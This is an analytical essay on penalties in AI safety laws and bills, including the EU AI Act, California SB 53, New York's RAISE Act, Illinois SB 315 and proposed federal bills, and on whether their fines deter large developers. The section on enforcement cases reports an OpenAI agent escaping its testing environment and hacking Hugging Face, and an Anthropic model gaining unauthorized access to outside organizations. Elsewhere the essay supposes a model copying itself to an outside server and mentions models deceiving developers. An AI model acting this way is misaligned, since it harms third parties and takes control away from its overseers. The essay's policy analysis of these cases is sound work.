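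California's law, SB 53, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties but allow fines of up to $3 million for violations after the first, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

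U.S. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed an AI Safety Board that would set binding standards, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Their bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which presumably means dissolving them.

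| Law or bill | Violation | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it | How violations come to light | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Banned practices | 7% of turnover or €35 million | National authorities | Complaints, inspections | In force |
| EU AI Act | Most other duties | 3% or €15 million | National authorities | Complaints, inspections | Partly in force; some rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 |
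| EU AI Act | Misleading the authorities | 1% or €7.5 million | National authorities | Checks on the information supplied | In force |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Breaking the rules, withholding information or refusing access | 3% or €15 million | European Commission | Information requests, tests of models, complaints | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Missing documents or incident reports, false statements, breaking the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | Published documents, incident reports, whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
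| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General | Published documents, incident reports, reports from the public | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus missing an audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General | As in New York, plus whistleblowers and yearly audits | Takes effect in 2027; audits start in 2028 |
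| New York and Illinois | Operating without filing a disclosure statement | $1,000 a day | State agencies | Public list of companies that have filed | Start January 1, 2027 |
| Schatz and Warner bill | Breaking federal standards | $250,000 per violation per day | Federal government, with standards from a new board | The board's risk evaluations | Introduced in September 2026; not law |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Breaking the pause or the ban | 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | New federal agency and the courts | Monitoring of frontier systems at every stage | Announced in September 2026; not law |

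The state fines may not last. A draft bill in the House of Representatives would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mills.

### How much the fines could deter

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, a Fortune article from November. At that rate, $1 million is about eight minutes of revenue, $250,000 is about two minutes, and the $1,000 daily fine for not filing a statement is about half a second.

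The table shows the largest gain that each penalty could outweigh, where p is the chance of having to pay. It assumes annual revenue of $68 billion, which is four quarters at Anthropic's latest rate, and a company value of $1.75 trillion.

| Penalty | Maximum | Largest gain deterred if p = 0.1 | Largest gain deterred if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not filing in New York or Illinois for a year | $365,000 | $36,500 | $182,500 |
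| First violation of a state law | $1 million | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
| Schatz and Warner bill, one violation lasting a year | $91 million | $9.1 million | $46 million |
| EU, 1% of turnover | $680 million | $68 million | $340 million |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $2.04 billion | $204 million | $1.02 billion |
| EU, 7% of turnover | $4.76 billion | $476 million | $2.38 billion |
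| Dissolving the company | $1.75 trillion | $175 billion | $875 billion |

The state fines are too small to influence a company of this size. Suppose a safety test would delay a new model by one day, and the model would raise revenue by 1 percent. The delay would cost the company about $1.85 million in sales, more than it would pay for a first violation even if the state were certain to collect the fine.

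Legislators originally proposed larger fines, but even $10 million is only about 80 minutes of Anthropic's sales. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York cut its $10 million and $30 million fines to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

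The EU's 3 percent limit is large enough to matter, but it would deter a violation that gains a company $1 billion only if p were above 0.49. The limit is also based on turnover in the preceding financial year, so it lags behind a fast-growing company's revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If its revenue stayed at that rate for a year, the maximum fine would be $168 million, less than a tenth of the figure in the table.

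Daily fines grow the longer a violation lasts, but so does the revenue from it. A 2025 bill in Congress would fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without joining a federal testing program. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* argues that this would hurt even the largest companies, but Anthropic takes in about $185 million a day. The minimum fine would be worth paying if the model earned the company more than $1 million a day in profit, which is about half of 1 percent of that revenue. The fine would deter violations only if courts set it well above the minimum.

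### Whether worse violations cost more

The state laws leave little room for marginal deterrence. In New York and Illinois, the fine for a first violation must reflect its severity but can't exceed $1 million, whether the developer publishes a document late or lies about a catastrophic risk. The limit rises to $3 million for any later violation, so a developer could be fined more for publishing a second document late than for lying about a catastrophic risk the first time.

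The EU's fines vary more, but the largest ones do not apply to the largest risks. A company can be fined up to 7 percent of its turnover for scoring citizens on their behavior, but only up to 3 percent for ignoring a catastrophic risk from its frontier model. Anyone who takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously would set the higher maximum for catastrophic risks.

The 1 percent fine for misleading national authorities may also be too low. Suppose a company with a turnover of $68 billion has a 50 percent chance of receiving a 7 percent fine, and a lie would reduce that chance to 40 percent. The lie saves the company $476 million on average. If the authorities discover the lie whenever they prove the original violation, the fine for lying adds only $272 million on average, so the company still gains by lying.

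Article 101 avoids this problem for frontier developers if the Commission fines them separately for lying. Misleading the Commission carries the same 3 percent limit as breaking the rules, so the same lie would save a developer $204 million and cost it $816 million.

### Protection against mistakes

Small fines do little harm to innocent developers. If half of all compliant developers were taken to court in California, and the court wrongly convicted 5 percent of them, compliant developers would pay $25,000 each on average. California and Illinois also excuse false statements that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

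A mistaken fine could cost a developer far more in the EU, but developers also have stronger protections there. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to send a developer its preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to reply and, if asked, show it the documents behind the findings. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These protections should make false convictions rarer, though they also give guilty developers more chances to escape punishment.

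### Incentives to report incidents

California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. None of these states imposes a fine for the incident itself, so a developer that followed its own framework risks no state fine by reporting it.

Reporting an incident can still be expensive. If bad publicity cut Anthropic's sales by 1 percent for one day, the loss would exceed the $1 million fine for a first failure to report. Illinois lowers this cost by exempting incident reports from its freedom of information law.

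A House bill would add another kind of protection. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9477*, the government could fine developers up to $2 million per violation per day, but nobody could use material created only for an incident report as evidence against the developer that created it. This protection would be a weaker incentive to report than the reduced fines that Kaplow and Shavell recommend, because the government could still punish the developer using other evidence. The daily fines could also discourage confessions, since a developer that had hidden a violation for a year could owe up to $730 million.

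The state laws may also leave the most useful warnings unreported. In Illinois, losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, although a separate rule covers some models that deceive their developers. California's legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. If a model copied itself to an outside server without deceiving or hurting anyone, its developer might not have to tell the state.

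### Keeping a model off the market

The Commission's strongest sanction is limiting a developer's access to European customers. It can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If a quarter of a company's $68 billion in sales came from the EU, losing those sales for a year would cost it $17 billion, more than eight times the maximum fine for a frontier model.

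In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the developer appears to have broken the rules. This fits the earlier argument that evidence too weak to justify punishment can still be enough to stop a dangerous project.

But a recall cannot retrieve a model whose weights the developer has published, and keeping a model off the market does not stop the developer from using it internally. New York requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* describes. Illinois has a similar rule, and both states enforce these duties with fines.

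New York and Illinois also have a requirement that resembles a license. A large developer may not train or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a statement that identifies the company and its main owners. But the New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026) sets the penalty for operating without this statement at $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. A year of the daily fine is less than Anthropic's sales in three minutes. New York can also take other enforcement action against companies that do not register, but a spokesperson would not say what kind, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

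### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar's summary has one penalty clause for anyone who tries to violate or get around "the pauses and prohibitions", and it does not separate minor breaches of the pause from building superintelligence. A company could therefore face dissolution for training a slightly more advanced model during the pause, and after that it would have nothing more to lose by building superintelligence.

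The prison terms are more flexible because judges could give less than the 20-year maximum for minor breaches. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the penalties include up to 20 years "in some cases", so the bill may distinguish between violations more than the summary does.

A lower penalty for breaching the pause would restore some marginal deterrence. If the fine were a tenth of the company's value, a company worth $1.75 trillion would still have almost $1.6 trillion to lose by going further. But with p at 0.1, the $175 billion fine would deter only breaches worth less than $17.5 billion to the company, so some developers that dissolution would have deterred might breach the pause.

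The definition of superintelligence is also very broad. It includes any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. AI has improved rapidly over the past year at work such as mathematics and coding (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*), so a prosecutor might argue that models already on sale meet the definition. The summary's other test, whether a system is capable of disempowering humanity, is closer to the actual danger, but a system has to meet only one of the two.

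Innocent developers would find the part about easy modification particularly hard to obey. A company might release a model that fell well short of human ability at most tasks, and users might make it much more capable by connecting it to new software. If courts tried half of all compliant developers and wrongly convicted 5 percent of those, a compliant company worth $1.75 trillion would expect to lose about $44 billion. Careful developers might leave the industry, or judges might interpret the law narrowly, as the Supreme Court did with the chemical weapons law.

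A clear approval process would reduce this risk. After the pause, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and an approved developer could show a court that it had followed the rules. During the pause, though, the agency would not yet have written those rules.

The prison terms would add deterrence for individuals. The researcher in the earlier example would pay $1 million to avoid each year in prison, so a 20-year sentence would deter a violation worth up to $2 million to them if p were 0.1, and up to $10 million if p were 0.5. Deterring an executive who expected to make billions would require a much higher chance of getting caught.

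### The first enforcement cases

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills gives the date as September 1, probably wrongly, since Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported the requests on August 26. More than 30 companies received them. The Commission did not name the companies, and it left out some developers with which it had recently been in close contact, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

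The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the office considered them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report.

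In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. If it does not, the chance of a fine under the Act is zero, even if the AI Office discovers them.

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 at least three times. In a framework published in May 2026, OpenAI promised to rate each new model in four risk categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. By mid-September it had released GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing these ratings, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

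OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with the law. It described a separate internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices met legal requirements. OpenAI did evaluate GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says this policy does not assess loss of control.

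If a court agreed with the Midas Project and counted three violations, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. If it counted each missing rating separately, the 12 violations would carry a maximum fine of $12 million.

The Midas Project could find the alleged violations by comparing OpenAI's promises with its published documents. This kind of violation is therefore almost certain to be detected, though a fine is less likely because only the Attorney General can sue. The EU's case also began with information the companies had disclosed. Neither case shows how often regulators would detect a violation that a developer tried to hide.

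Finding hidden violations requires more access and more people. The Commission can demand the same access to a model, including its weights, that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logs that would show what the evaluators tested. But in a report cited by Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the organization Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

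American states rely more on insiders and auditors. In California, courts can require an employer accused of retaliating against a whistleblower to prove that it did not, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. But legislators removed contractors from this protection and dropped a plan for independent audits, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

Illinois will require annual audits. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on what it finds. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the earlier objection to private certifiers also applies.

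### The case for low fines and the case for prison

Supporters of the state laws argue that governments do not yet know enough to write detailed safety rules. According to Ziosi, acting too early could lock in bad policies, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions and requires them to publish evidence that the state can check. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly treats mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

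Low fines suit this approach because developers decide what to promise, and a $1 billion fine for broken promises would encourage every developer to promise less. OpenAI, for example, could have avoided the Midas Project's complaint by never promising risk ratings. But this doesn't justify a low fine when a developer publishes no framework, hides an incident or lies about a danger it knows about.

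Modest fines may also have made the laws easier to pass. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, and only five legislators voted against it, according to the Daily Herald. By contrast, the Sanders and Casar bill has little chance in the current Congress.

Supporters of that bill think superintelligence is too dangerous for anyone to build. Fortune quotes Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of current AI development. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that companies should not take the gamble. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms in their bill to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

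Nobody knows which precautions will work, as supporters of low fines rightly say, so a developer should not face ruin because a reasonable precaution failed. But that uncertainty is no reason to spare a developer that secretly trains a model above a clear legal limit. Courts can apply such a limit with fewer mistakes than they would make in judging precautions.
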